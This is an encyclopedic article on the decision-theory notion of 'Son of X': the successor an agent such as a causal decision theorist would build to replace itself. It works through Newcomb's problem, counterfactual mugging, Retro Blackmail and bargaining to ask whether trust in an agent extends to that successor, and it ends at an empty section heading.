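# Son of X: does trust in an agent extend to the successor it builds?

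## Agents that choose their own replacements

"Son of X" is an informal term in decision theory for the agent that an agent X would turn itself into, or build to replace itself, if it could choose freely. The X is usually the name of a theory, so "Son of CDT" means whatever a follower of causal decision theory would replace itself with. Researchers who study idealised artificial agents use the term because followers of some well-known decision theories can conclude, by those theories' own standards, that they would do better as another kind of agent. The debate about Son of X is over how far someone who trusts the original agent should also trust its replacement.

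A decision theory is a rule that takes a description of a situation and an agent's preferences and picks out the best act open to that agent. Most decision theories do this by way of expected utility. The utility of an outcome is a number for how much the agent values it. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability if the agent performs the act:

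EU(act) = Σ P(outcome, if act) × U(outcome)

An agent that values money dollar for dollar, as every agent below does, gives a one-in-four chance of $80 an expected utility of 20.

Most of the difficulty lies in interpreting the words "if the agent performs the act". *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) illustrates this with a deterministic program in a deterministic world. The program will perform exactly one act, so to compare that act with the alternatives, it has to work out what would happen in situations that will never arise. Causal and evidential decision theory construct these situations differently, but in most everyday choices the difference does not affect what the agent does.

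### Newcomb's problem

The standard case where it does have an effect is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick introduced to the literature in 1969. An agent faces two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only the opaque one. Earlier, a predictor with an excellent record studied the agent and put the million in the opaque box only if it expected the agent to take that box alone. The contents are now fixed.

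Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent chooses the act that has the highest expected utility on the supposition that the agent takes it. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time. If the agent takes only the opaque box, the million is very probably there, and the expected utility is 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. If it takes both boxes, the million is very probably missing, and the expected utility is 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000. The EDT agent therefore takes one box, and it would do the same with any predictor that is right more than 50.05% of the time.

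Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule of choosing the act whose causal effects have the highest expected utility. In Newcomb's problem, taking a box has no effect on what somebody put in it yesterday. Let q be the probability that the million is there. One box is worth q × $1,000,000 and two boxes are worth q × $1,000,000 + $1,000, so the CDT agent takes both whatever q is. Soares and Fallenstein describe a way to make this exact, taken from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The agent draws a graph of what causes what, cuts every arrow into its act, sets the act by hand, and follows only the arrows out of it. No arrow leads from the act to the prediction.

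One-boxers point out that they nearly always leave with $1,000,000, while two-boxers nearly always leave with $1,000. Two-boxers answer that the predictor has chosen to reward a foolish habit, and that anyone facing the boxes gets $1,000 more by taking both, whether or not the million is there. Neither camp has persuaded the other, and new papers on the problem continue to appear, including *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026).

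The million does not show that EDT is the better theory, because EDT agents lose heavily in a case given by Soares and Fallenstein. An agent has invested in a company and sees a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher knows whether the scandal is coming and can predict the agent perfectly. The researcher writes to ask for $100 million, and sends the letter only if there is no scandal and the agent would pay, or there is a scandal and the agent would refuse. The letter explains all this. An EDT agent that reads it reasons that if it pays, there is no scandal and it loses $100 million, but if it refuses, there is a scandal and it loses $150 million. So it pays, although paying does nothing to prevent a scandal. An agent disposed to pay gets the letter in the 99.6% of cases without a scandal, and its expected loss is about $100.2 million. An agent disposed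 to refuse, as a CDT agent is, expects to lose $0.6 million. The philosopher David Lewis called this sort of behaviour by EDT agents "an irrational policy of managing the news", and it is one reason why many decision theorists prefer CDT.

### Counterfactual mugging

In both theories, the agent takes in what it has observed and then looks for the best act. A second puzzle challenges that order. Vladimir Nesov described it in *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) with stakes of $100 and $10,000; the version here uses smaller sums to keep the arithmetic simple. Omega, the usual name for an honest and reliable predictor in these puzzles, tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it gives the agent $100, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads.

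Before the toss, being an agent that pays is worth 0.5 × (−$10) + 0.5 × $100 = $45, and being an agent that refuses is worth $0. If the coin comes up heads, Omega asks for the $10. Paying then costs $10 and brings nothing back, because the $100 depended on the coin coming up tails. *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* stresses that the 0.5 probabilities apply before the toss. An agent that has seen heads gives heads a probability of 1, so paying is now worth −$10 and refusing is worth $0.

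According to the LessWrong Wiki entry *Counterfactual mugging*, neither a CDT agent nor an EDT agent pays at that point. Paying causes nothing good, and once the agent knows how the coin fell, paying isn't evidence of anything good either. If Omega were going to play again, even a CDT agent might have reason to pay, to earn the prize in a later round. Nesov rules this out by stipulating that the agent's decision will change nothing else in its life.

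Under updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, the agent pays. A UDT agent chooses as it would have wanted to commit to choosing before making its observations. It compares policies, each of which assigns an action to every observation it might make, and finds the one with the highest expected utility under its prior, the set of probabilities it holds before taking its observations into account. It then takes the action that this policy assigns to what it has observed. In the mugging, the policy "pay on heads" has an expected value of $45 and "refuse on heads" has an expected value of $0, so the agent pays when it sees heads. It uses the observation only to look up its action, without reconsidering the policy.

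Many people find it absurd to hand over $10 because of what would have happened if a coin had landed the other way. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes a card game with the same structure that makes the choice seem less absurd. Alice draws a card, high or low with equal chance, and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. If she draws a low card and shows it, Bob says 0 and she loses nothing, which is the best possible result. But Bob is good at working out how Alice thinks. If she is someone who shows low cards, he can infer that a hidden card is high, so she loses a full dollar whenever she draws high. She then loses an average of 50 cents a game. If she never shows her card, Bob can only say one half, and she loses 25 cents every time. An agent that always takes the act that is best now would show the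 low card, so it could not keep a high card secret from Bob. Alice with a low card is in the same position as the agent that has just seen heads, because the act that is best now belongs to a policy that was worse beforehand.

Besides choosing whole policies, a UDT agent takes account of predictors. When Omega predicts the agent, it in effect works through the agent's own way of deciding, and the agent counts that as another place where its decision has consequences. UDT belongs to a family called logical decision theory (LDT), in which an agent chooses as if setting the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure runs or someone predicts it. Another member is functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Soares defend in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017). Their agent asks itself, "Which output of this very function would yield the best outcome?" In Newcomb's problem, that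 output appears in both the predictor's forecast and the agent's own choice, so the agent takes one box. A philosopher who refereed the paper for a journal recommended major revisions, and the editors rejected it. The referee then published the report as *On Functional Decision Theory*, to argue that the account is wrong and to explain why academic philosophers have been slow to take it up. Soares and Fallenstein, who favour this approach, conceded in 2014 that nobody had a fully satisfactory way to formalise what would happen if a procedure's output were different.

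### Rewriting oneself and building a successor

In each of these puzzles, an agent X could profit from being a different agent by the time the predictor examines it. X might rewrite its own program, or it might build a separate machine, hand over its money and tools, and shut itself down. In either case, the agent that then acts in X's place is called X's successor.

For most purposes, rewriting itself and building a successor are the same choice for an agent X. Either way, control of X's resources passes from one decision procedure to another. If X cares only about what happens in the world, it has no reason to care whether the new program runs on the old hardware or on another machine. Demski and Garrabrant treat the cases together largely for this reason. Their description of an initial agent that must decide exactly what successor to make also covers an agent that learns over time, one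 that makes a large improvement to itself, and one that builds a powerful tool. But an agent that values its own survival for its own sake will prefer a rewrite to a shutdown, if it thinks it would survive a rewrite at all, and one route may take more resources than the other.

It also matters that the original agent stops running. Suppose a CDT agent knows that a counterfactual mugging is coming. Before the coin toss, it builds a deputy that will pay on heads, which would be worth $45 in expectation if the deputy were free to pay. But the original keeps running and keeps control of the bank account. When the coin lands on heads, the deputy tries to pay the $10 and the original blocks it, because the payment would now bring nothing back. Omega can foresee the block, so it would have paid nothing on tails, and the agent gains nothing by building the deputy. Something similar happens if an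 agent sends a one-boxing deputy into Newcomb's problem and then goes in afterwards to take the $1,000.

An agent that keeps running after it builds a successor, and keeps a veto over it, loses the commitment that made the successor worth building. Planning is also harder, because the agent has to consider how it and a successor that chooses differently will treat each other. But it still has a chance to notice that it built the successor badly and fix it, which an agent that rewrites itself completely does not. Discussions of Son of X assume a full handover, so they treat self-rewriting and building a successor as one decision.

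### Son of X and reflective stability

Son of X is the successor that X would choose by its own standards if it could choose freely. If EU_X(s) is the expected utility, by X's estimate, of letting agent s take over, then Son of X is the agent with the highest EU_X(s) among all those X could install, including X itself.

The subscript refers to X's standards, which include its preferences, its probabilities and its way of constructing "what would happen if". A CDT agent and an EDT agent with the same preferences and probabilities may therefore choose different successors. Someone with different standards may think X chose poorly. "Free choice" is an idealisation that ignores whether X has the resources to build a candidate and whether it is clever enough to find the best one.

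Sometimes the best candidate is X itself. An agent is reflectively stable if it would not choose to become a different kind of agent; in the notation above, no s has a higher EU_X(s) than X. A stable agent is not necessarily a good one, because the agent is rating itself. For example, an agent that wrongly believes any change to its code would destroy it is stable. Stability also depends on the situations the agent expects to face. A CDT agent has no reason to change if it is sure it will never deal with a predictor, a copy of itself or anyone else who responds to how it decides.

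Suppose a CDT agent expects to face Newcomb's problem tomorrow, and the predictor has not examined it yet. The agent can causally affect the prediction by changing itself today. If it becomes a one-boxer, it will get $1,000,000 instead of the $1,000 it would get by staying as it is, so by CDT's own standard it should stop being a CDT agent.

Soares and Fallenstein call a theory with this property "unstable under reflection" and say that EDT has a similar weakness. In the example of the letter about the scandal, an EDT agent that thinks about the researcher before any letter arrives expects to lose $100.2 million if it is the kind of agent that pays and $0.6 million if it is the kind that refuses, so it will turn itself into an agent that refuses. A UDT agent has nothing to gain by rewriting itself before these puzzles, since it already acts as it would have committed to act. It is harder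 to say what a CDT agent would build in its own place than the Newcomb example suggests, because that example assumes the predictor hasn't yet looked at the agent.

Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, discussed these successors in the post "Updatelessness and Son of X" and found them unsatisfying to reason about. GreaterWrong (2016), a mirror of the discussion forum LessWrong, dates the post to 4 November 2016. Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment, replied in a comment. He addressed a question that applies to any agent that can replace itself: if we trust X, must we also trust its replacement?

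## What a causal decision theorist would build

Decision theorists have worked out Son of CDT in more detail than any other successor. The Newcomb example above suggested that a CDT agent would turn itself into a one-boxer, but the predictor in that example had not yet looked at the agent. If the predictor has already looked, the agent's calculation favors two-boxing. An agent that may meet either kind of predictor therefore has a reason to build a successor that treats them differently.

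### One child, two predictors

Suppose a CDT agent, the parent, writes the code for a child that will face Newcomb's problem in its place, and then shuts down. The parent cares only about how much money the child collects, and the predictor is always right. The predictor may have read the child's finished code before deciding whether to fill the box. Or it may have examined the parent beforehand, worked out what child the parent would write, and decided on that basis. The table shows how much the parent calculates the child will collect.

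| What the predictor examined | Child takes one box | Child takes both boxes | Parent's preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The child's finished code | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | One box, by $999,000 |
| The parent, and the million is there | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 | Both boxes, by $1,000 |
| The parent, and the million is missing | $0 | $1,000 | Both boxes, by $1,000 |

In the first row, the code the parent writes causes the prediction, so the parent writes a one-boxer. Two-boxers and one-boxers agree that it should. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz calls it uncontroversial that anyone who can commit to one-boxing before the prediction should do so.

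In the other two rows, the box is already full or empty when the parent starts writing the child's code, and a two-boxing child collects $1,000 more either way. A perfect predictor would never let a one-boxing child find an empty box or a two-boxing child find a full one. The parent still includes both outcomes in its calculation, because it considers what would happen if it wrote different code while the contents of the box stayed the same.

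Now suppose the parent isn't sure which predictor its child will meet, and gives probability r to the one that reads the child's code. If the parent must choose between a child that always takes one box and a child that always takes both, the one-boxer is better when r × $999,000 is more than (1 − r) × $1,000, that is, when r is above 0.001. A CDT parent with only these two options would therefore nearly always build the one-boxer. If it can choose any design, it can do slightly better by building a child that checks what the predictor examined and takes both boxes if the predictor examined the parent. The parent values this extra clause at (1 − r) × $1,000, and will include it if writing it costs less than that.

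### The cutoff

Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers*, a draft from an online encyclopedia that hosted much of the early writing on LDT, illustrates the same design with a timed example. A CDT agent gains the power to rewrite itself at 7am, and Omega offers it the boxes at 9am. The agent will want its later self to take one box if Omega scanned its brain at 8am and both boxes if Omega scanned it at 6am. Omega is equally well informed in both cases, since it can foresee the rewrite and its consequences from the 6am scan, but the agent doesn't count itself as able to affect a forecast based on that earlier scan.

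The same split appears when the agent plays the Prisoner's Dilemma against a clone of itself. Each player chooses to cooperate or defect. They get $2 each if both cooperate and $1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $3 and the other gets nothing. A clone made after 7am inherits whatever code the agent wrote at 7am, so by writing code that cooperates, the agent causes both players to cooperate and earns $2 instead of $1. A clone made at 6am makes an identical rewrite at 7am, but the agent doesn't cause it to. If p is the probability that this clone cooperates, cooperating earns 2p dollars on average and defecting earns 2p + 1, so the agent writes code that defects, and so does the clone.

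Soares and Fallenstein give the agent two chances to rewrite itself, one before the copying and one after. It takes the first if it can. If it misses the first, it turns down the second, although it has the same preferences on both occasions and faces the same game. All that has changed is the moment from which it traces the effects of its choice. They conclude that at any time t, CDT recommends becoming an agent that forever afterwards does whatever was best by a causal calculation made at t. In symbols, the child follows the policy π that has the highest

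EU_t(π) = Σ P_t(outcome, if the parent installs π at time t) × U(outcome)

where the parent works out P_t from the kind of causal graph described earlier. If an arrow from the installation reaches a prediction, that prediction changes with π, and the child behaves towards it as an LDT agent would. Any other prediction stays the same whatever π is, and the child behaves towards it as a CDT agent would. This is the design that Arbital attributes to Son of CDT: LDT for correlations formed after 7am and CDT for correlations formed before. The attribution is informal, a statement of what advocates of LDT "in general" think the algorithm works out to.

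To get the million from the 8am Omega, the agent must stop its later self from changing its mind. Arbital describes a CDT agent that tries to do this without rewriting itself. Before Omega arrives, it pays $100 for an assistant to threaten to shoot it unless it leaves the $1,000 behind. If it later gets an unexpected chance to send the assistant away, it will pay another $100 to do so, even if it believes that Omega foresaw this and left the box empty. A complete rewrite avoids this problem because no CDT agent is left to pay the second $100.

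The child keeps its 7am cutoff when it builds successors of its own. Suppose it is designing a grandchild at 10am, before Omega offers the boxes. A fresh CDT agent would treat an 8am scan as already fixed and build a successor that two-boxes against it. But the child still evaluates policies as its parent did at 7am, and by that calculation the 8am forecast depends on the child's code, including any tendency to build two-boxing grandchildren. With that tendency, the grandchild would get $1,000 instead of $1,000,000. Against a 6am scan, the 7am calculation still favours taking both boxes. The child therefore gives the grandchild the 7am cutoff too, and every later descendant inherits it. Arbital's *Son of CDT* calls the moment when the CDT agent first wrote the code one of "magical significance" for the whole line.

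So Son of CDT is reflectively stable, although CDT is not. Son of CDT also differs depending on when the handover happens. If a CDT agent puts off the rewrite from 7am to 10am, its descendants will two-box against every scan made in those three hours and lose $999,000 on each.

### A time or a causal boundary?

The formula depends on whether installing the child's policy causally affects the prediction, not on when Omega makes it, although time is an easy way to describe the design. Suppose Omega takes a snapshot of the parent at 6:59am, stores it until 9am, and then works out from the snapshot alone what the child will do. Omega makes this prediction two hours after the parent creates the child, but nothing the parent did at 7am affected it, so the parent wants the child to take both boxes.

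Distance can have the same effect as an old snapshot. If a predictor is too far away for any signal from the handover to have reached it, the parent considers its forecast outside the child's control, even if it was made after the handover. If two predictors made the same forecast in the same minute, one from an old snapshot of the parent and the other by looking at the child, the child would take one box only from the second. Arbital's *Son of CDT* accordingly uses a causal test, which is whether Omega's knowledge is causally downstream of the child's creation. "After 7am" is a good approximation to this test as long as every predictor works from a fresh scan.

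A child with a causal boundary needs to know where a forecast came from, which is harder to find out than the time. If it can't tell, the earlier arithmetic applies, and it should take one box as long as there is more than a one-in-a-thousand chance that the forecast came from its own code. The same applies if the predictor scanned the parent at 6am but has since looked at the child, and might have corrected its forecast if it had seen something unexpected. In practice, a Son of CDT facing Newcomb's problem would take both boxes only if it was almost certain that the predictor had used no information from after the handover, so it would often be hard to distinguish from an LDT agent.

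### Why the parent does not build a full LDT child

Some LessWrong commenters doubt that a CDT parent would give its child the cutoff at all. One example is a parent that wants to maximise the number of paperclips. It can keep control, hand over to a child with a 7am cutoff, or hand over to a full LDT child, which one-boxes no matter when the prediction was made. The full LDT child does better in problems whose correlations date from before 7am, so it ends up with more resources and makes more paperclips. A CDT agent picks the option that causes the most paperclips, so they conclude that it will build the full LDT child.

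If the example uses money instead of paperclips and a 6am scan, the parent can accept nearly all of this. It agrees that full LDT children collect $1,000,000 and children with a cutoff collect $1,000, and that it should build whichever child would cause the most money to come in. But it rejects the step from "parents that build LDT children end up with more" to "building an LDT child would cause me to end up with more". Whether or not the million is there, a child with the cutoff will bring in $1,000 more than an LDT child. The parent may be nearly certain that it is the kind of parent whose box is empty, but its choice of child can't change that, because Omega fixed the box's contents at 6am and the parent is writing the child's code at 7am.

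This is the old dispute about Newcomb's problem, with writing a program in place of taking a box. CDT has no special rule for acts of programming. A parent that would build an LDT child because such parents tend to find full boxes would also take one box itself because one-boxers tend to find full boxes, so it would not be a CDT agent. One commenter who had pressed the objection later explained that they had been picturing an Omega that revises its forecast when a successor appears. In that case the handover causally affects the forecast, so the child with the cutoff takes one box, as the LDT child does, and gets the same million.

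The objection does show that the design depends heavily on what the parent expects its child to meet. If the cutoff clause takes too much work to write, the parent will leave it out. If the parent expects predictors that reward a certain way of reasoning, it will build a child that reasons that way. Arbital describes a hypothetical being called Upsilon that puts the million in the box only for agents that choose one-boxing because it comes first in alphabetical order. A CDT parent that expects its child to meet Upsilon should build one that chooses alphabetically. "LDT with a cutoff" is the answer only under the fairness assumption, which holds that an agent's results depend on what it does and would do, not on how it reasons.

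### Retro Blackmail

In Newcomb's problem, the cutoff costs the child money. Soares and Fallenstein use a second case, the Retro Blackmail problem, to show that the cutoff can also leave the child open to extortion.

They begin with an ordinary version, in which a researcher who can predict the agent perfectly from its source code has written a virus that would crash the market. The crash would cost the agent and the researcher at least $150 million each, and once the virus is out, it can be stopped only if the agent wires the researcher $100 million within a day. The researcher is very risk-averse and will release the virus only if sure that the agent will pay. A CDT agent would pay after the release, because losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million. The researcher foresees this and releases the virus. If a CDT agent could rewrite itself before the researcher got its code,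 it would therefore make itself refuse to pay, and the researcher would not release the virus.

The retro version changes the order of events:

1. The researcher obtains the agent's original source code.
2. The agent, which knows the whole situation, gets a chance to rewrite itself.
3. The researcher uses the original code to predict whether the agent has rewritten itself and whether it will pay, and decides whether to release the virus.
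4. If the virus is out, the agent either pays $100 million or loses $150 million.

The agent's best move at step 2 is to make itself refuse. If it would do this, the researcher can tell from the original code, and there will be no virus and no loss.

But a CDT agent doesn't rewrite itself to refuse. Let d be the probability that the researcher releases the virus. The researcher will decide using a copy of the agent's original code, and nothing the agent does to itself at step 2 can change that copy, so the agent treats d as fixed. It expects to lose d × $100 million if it stays as it is and d × $150 million if it makes itself refuse. For any d above zero, the rewrite looks like a mistake. If the agent is certain that the researcher will release the virus, the rewrite looks $50 million worse than doing nothing, and Soares and Fallenstein point out that such an agent would pay $49 million to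 prevent the rewrite.

Son of CDT also pays, and an early handover doesn't help. Even if the agent could rewrite itself in its first moment of existence, before the researcher had seen anything, its original code would already exist. A retro-blackmailer consults that original code, and no rewrite by the agent can causally affect it. The programmers could have affected what the researcher later read by writing a refusal to pay into the original code, so even a programmer who reasons causally has grounds to build in a refusal that the agent will never adopt for itself.

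Choosing whole policies in advance doesn't help the agent either if it still evaluates them causally. Soares and Fallenstein consider a variant of CDT that does this, and it refuses in the ordinary blackmail problem but pays in the retro one. A UDT agent refuses in both, without having to rewrite itself. In one version of UDT, the agent ranks the possible outcomes (here, losses of nothing, $100 million and $150 million) and looks for a policy that it can prove leads to the best one. It can't prove that paying leads to no loss, because the researcher sends the virus if the agent pays, but it can prove that refusing does, because the researcher's forecast comes from the same algorithm and so is also a refusal.

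Soares and Fallenstein attribute EDT's instability to "similar reasons", without going into detail. The similarity is looser than this suggests. At step 2, before it knows whether there is a virus, an EDT agent would regard its own rewrite as excellent evidence that the researcher had foreseen it. It would expect to lose nothing if it made itself refuse and $100 million if it did not, so it would make the change that a CDT agent rejects. If it has no chance to do this before learning that the virus is out, it expects to lose $100 million if it pays and $150 million if it refuses, so it pays. The EDT agent's difficulty therefore comes from what it has already observed, whereas a CDT agent's successors fail to take account of whatever their ancestor could not cause.

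Retro Blackmail needs an unusual villain who has the agent's original code, can make perfect predictions from it, is honest, and is willing to lose $150 million if the prediction is wrong. But the agent never chose to give the villain this advantage, and nothing in the agent's own standards would lead it to take the advantage away.

### The ultimatum game

The same weakness appears in a more ordinary setting, bargaining. In the ultimatum game, a proposer suggests how to split $10 with a responder, and if the responder refuses, neither gets anything. A CDT responder accepts $1, since by then the alternative is nothing. Arbital claims that an LDT agent playing a CDT agent gets $9 in either role if each knows the other's code. As proposer, the LDT agent offers $1 and the CDT agent accepts. As responder, it has a policy of refusing anything below $9, and the CDT agent, knowing this, offers $9.

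Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that a CDT agent that saw this coming would not build a tougher child, and that LDT agents could take nearly everything from CDT agents' descendants as well. In his version, the LDT agent refuses any offer short of $9.99 from the CDT agent or anything it builds. The parent sees this policy as a fact about the world that its choice of child won't affect. Given that fact, a child that gives in gets one cent and a child that holds out gets nothing, so the parent builds a child that gives in. The LDT agent predicted this, which is why its policy is profitable. The parent could have made the policy unprofitable by being an agent that builds stubborn children, but it doesn't count this as something it controls.

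The argument works only if the LDT agent's policy depends on the parent. If the LDT agent instead reads the child's code and responds to that, the parent can influence the response through the code it writes, so it has every reason to build a child that bargains well. In Arbital's sketch, such a child would accept any offer of at least $5, which it considers fair, and accept lower offers just often enough to make them unprofitable. For example, it would accept $4 about 83% of the time, so a proposer who tried to keep $6 would expect to get $4.98, slightly less than the $5 from an even split.

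Yudkowsky made his claim in a discussion about whether a superintelligent AI could safely start out as a CDT agent. Another participant questioned how an LDT agent would decide which agents to treat as CDT's children. If it treated any kind of descendant fairly, CDT parents would build that kind. Otherwise, it would have to exploit everything built after the first CDT agent existed, which might include other LDT agents if some humans already reason as CDT agents do. The same critic thought the issue might never arise, because an AI powerful enough to prevent rivals from appearing would never have to bargain with one. A third participant asked how the LDT agent would learn the child's history. A child that could hide its origins, or just leave them in doubt, might escape exploitation.

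Yudkowsky answered that Son of CDT is a particular algorithm that CDT agents will tend to converge on, and that it is as easy to exploit as CDT itself. The Upsilon case makes this hard to accept in full, because a change in what the parent expects there leads it to build a different child. But a narrower version of his argument still holds. If an LDT agent settles its policy by predicting a CDT parent, and nothing about the child can change that policy afterwards, the parent will knowingly build a child that loses.

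The players' ability to see each other's code also matters. Yudkowsky (2016), in *99LDT x 1CDT oneshot PD tournament as arguable counterexample*, records an example from Wei Dai in which a CDT agent does better than LDT agents. One CDT agent and 99 LDT agents play one-shot Prisoner's Dilemmas without seeing each other's code. The LDT agents have to cooperate with everyone, or they would end up defecting against each other, and the CDT agent defects against them all. With the payoffs given earlier, the CDT agent earns $3 a game, while each LDT agent averages about $1.98.

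### The possibility of being the simulation

So far the CDT agent has been sure that it is the real agent, acting after the forecast. Some defenders of one-boxing think this certainty is unjustified. A good way to predict an agent is to simulate it, and a simulated agent looking at two boxes can't tell that it is a simulation. In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) work out what follows if a CDT agent allows that it might be a simulation.

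Suppose the agent assigns probability 0.5 to being the simulation. If it is, its choice causes the predictor to fill the box or leave it empty, so one-boxing is worth $1,000,000 more than two-boxing. If it is the real agent, one-boxing costs it $1,000. The expected advantage of one-boxing is 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500. Any probability above about one in a thousand is enough to make a CDT agent take one box, for purely causal reasons. This requires the simulated agent to care about what the real one collects, since it will never spend any money itself.

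If this is right, the cutoff disappears too. A parent writing its child's code at 7am might be the parent in Omega's 6am simulation, in which case the code it writes determines whether the box is full. It then has a causal reason to write a child that one-boxes against 6am scans. The same reasoning applies to Retro Blackmail, where the agent at step 2 might be the researcher's simulation. If it is, rewriting itself to refuse to pay would stop the virus and save the real agent $100 million. If it is the real agent and the virus is certain to come, the same rewrite would cost it $50 million. So it should make itself refuse if it thinks the chance of being the simulation is more than one in three.

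Cooper and colleagues ask how far the approach extends to predictors that don't run simulations. In one of their cases, Dorothea plays a Prisoner's Dilemma against her twin Theodora, who thinks much as she does but is less decisive. Theodora has to decide twice, because a drug makes her forget the first occasion. If Dorothea cooperates with probability p, Theodora cooperates each time with probability 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³. Theodora isn't simulating Dorothea, but the formula is the same as if she ran three simulations of her, followed the majority with probability 5/6, and did the opposite otherwise. Two decisions would involve six simulated Dorotheas alongside the real one, so Dorothea can reason as if she had a 6/7 chance of being simulated.

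They prove that if the other party's behaviour varies smoothly with the agent's, there are always beliefs of this kind under which a CDT agent can settle on the policy it would have wanted to commit to in advance. The agent may also be able to settle on worse policies, so the result doesn't guarantee that it will adopt the best one. But Cooper and colleagues prove that the approach fails for some problems in which the other party's behaviour jumps as the agent's changes. In those problems, no reasonable set of beliefs works. "Reasonable" here means roughly that the agent takes seriously the chance of being any exact copy that might exist, and gives no weight to being in situations that can't occur.

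The hardest case for a defender of CDT is a predictor that bases its forecast on something other than the agent's reasoning, such as the agent's DNA at birth. According to Cooper and colleagues, if the agent is certain who it is, then under CDT it should two-box here, and should commit to two-boxing if it gets the chance at any time after it is born. Only someone who could choose the agent's genes before its birth would have a causal reason to choose one-boxing. The simulation reply covers this case only if the agent thinks it might itself be the forecast, even though reading its genes doesn't involve running its deliberations. Cooper and colleagues offer an argument that the agent should think this. If something is certain to act exactly as the agent does, perhaps the agent should treat it as an exact copy, whatever it is made of. A causal decision theorist who accepts this argument accepts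 much more than the possibility of being in a computer simulation.

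## Two complaints: the successor is opaque and unmotivated

Garrabrant had two complaints about successors like Son of CDT. He called them opaque, because it takes two steps to work out what they will do and the second step concerns an unfamiliar agent. He also called them unmotivated, because someone with good reasons to like an agent X may have none to like whatever X turns into. He spent only a few sentences on each complaint and left some of the reasoning for the reader to fill in.

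### The argument from opacity

Spelled out, the complaint about opacity is this argument:

1. If X gets the chance, it will replace itself with Son of X, and what happens afterwards will depend on what Son of X does.
2. To predict what Son of X will do, one has to work out which agent X would choose, and then what that agent would do.
3. One probably understands the chosen agent much less well than one understands X.
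4. So someone who understands X well may still be badly placed to predict what will happen if X is built.

Premise 1 applies to any X that isn't reflectively stable in the situations it expects to face. Arbital's computer-science version of the point is that no sufficiently advanced AI would keep using such a theory for more than 500 milliseconds. If so, a thorough understanding of X would apply to the AI for at most half a second.

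Premise 3 is vaguer, because someone might fail to understand Son of X in several ways. They might not know its design (its goals and the rule by which it chooses), which particular actions it will take, or how good the results will be. A person can know some of these without the others. For example, a casino that understands how a roulette wheel works can't predict the next number, but it can forecast fairly well what the wheel will earn in a year.

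### Predicting a win without predicting the moves

Hidden actions are the least worrying of these. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* describes how people thinking about a program more intelligent than they are become less sure exactly what it will do and more sure how things will end. The name comes from the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who once tried to write about a human of greatly amplified intelligence. An editor wrote in a rejection letter, "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

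The standard example is Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in the 1990s. Anyone who could predict all of Deep Blue's moves could play as well as it did by making those moves. Its programmers therefore gave up the ability to foresee its moves when they made it better at chess than they were, but they still knew that it would try to win.

A person can be confident about the result of a game without being able to predict the moves. Suppose an amateur has no idea what Deep Blue will do next and gives each of its 20 legal moves a probability of 5%. Arbital describes a second opponent, RandomBlue, that picks its moves at random according to the amateur's probabilities. The amateur's forecast of the next move is the same for both opponents, but the amateur expects to lose to Deep Blue and to do much better against RandomBlue. A reasoner with unlimited computing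 power could work out the likely result from the forecasts for each position, but the amateur can't.

Once the amateur has opinions about which moves are likely, a surprising move is also bad news for the amateur if Deep Blue makes it and good news if RandomBlue does. Deep Blue plays only the move it rates highest, so a surprising move probably has some merit the amateur missed. A surprising move by RandomBlue is probably just a bad move. *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) quotes Yudkowsky making the same contrast in 2008 between the creativity of an intelligent agent and the noise of a random number generator.

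The complaint that Son of X is opaque is weak if it concerns only particular actions, because X is opaque in the same way. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, point out that a parent can't check in advance what a smarter successor would do in every situation, because a parent that could would already be as smart as the successor. They contrast a military drone, which engineers could verify against rules of engagement, with an artificial general that has to run a whole war. Whoever builds the general has to reason about it abstractly, without going through its decisions beforehand. Researchers have since looked for theorems about when an agent can trust a successor on the basis of such abstract reasoning. If ignorance of a successor's actions were a sufficient objection, nobody could ever have a good reason to build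 something smarter than themselves.

### Why the design still matters

The chess example works because the onlooker already knows a good deal about the player. *Belief in Intelligence* (Read the Sequences) illustrates this with a visitor whose friend drives them to the airport through a strange city. The visitor can't predict a single turn but is confident of arriving, because they believe the friend wants them to catch the flight, plans well enough to manage it, and knows the roads. If the friend secretly wanted the visitor to stay another night, the same skill and knowledge would make arrival less likely.

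These are beliefs about the driver's design and how it fits the city. Deep Blue's programmers knew the equivalent about their program because they had written its search through possible continuations, and the rules of chess define what counts as a win. But according to premise 3, Son of X's design is unfamiliar. Its goals can be questioned too. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent called Emmy who can improve herself, and ask how she can be sure that she won't change her original goals in ways she wouldn't want.

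Retro Blackmail shows how someone who ignores the design can get the results wrong. Suppose an investor knows only that a highly competent agent, which cares about nothing but money, chose Son of CDT for its ability to make money. The investor reasons as one would about Kasparov and predicts that Son of CDT will be hard to extort. But it pays, even though it wants the money and doesn't lack intelligence. It pays because of the cutoff, which the investor could have learned about only by studying its design.

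Chess also differs from the wider world in that its rules limit what a player can do. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, notes that a novice can't imagine everything a strong chess program might do on the board, but can be sure that it won't upset the board. A successor with money and tools may have options that nobody has thought of. Because there is no short list of legal moves, the onlooker can be confident about the results only if they know what the successor is trying to achieve.

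In very simple settings, by contrast, the successor's design is the hard part and its actions follow easily from it. Arbital notes that a clever agent can still be predictable in a small, closed domain, because the onlooker may already know the best play. Newcomb's problem has only two options, and anyone who knows Son of CDT's cutoff can predict which one it will take in each version.

### Degrees of opacity

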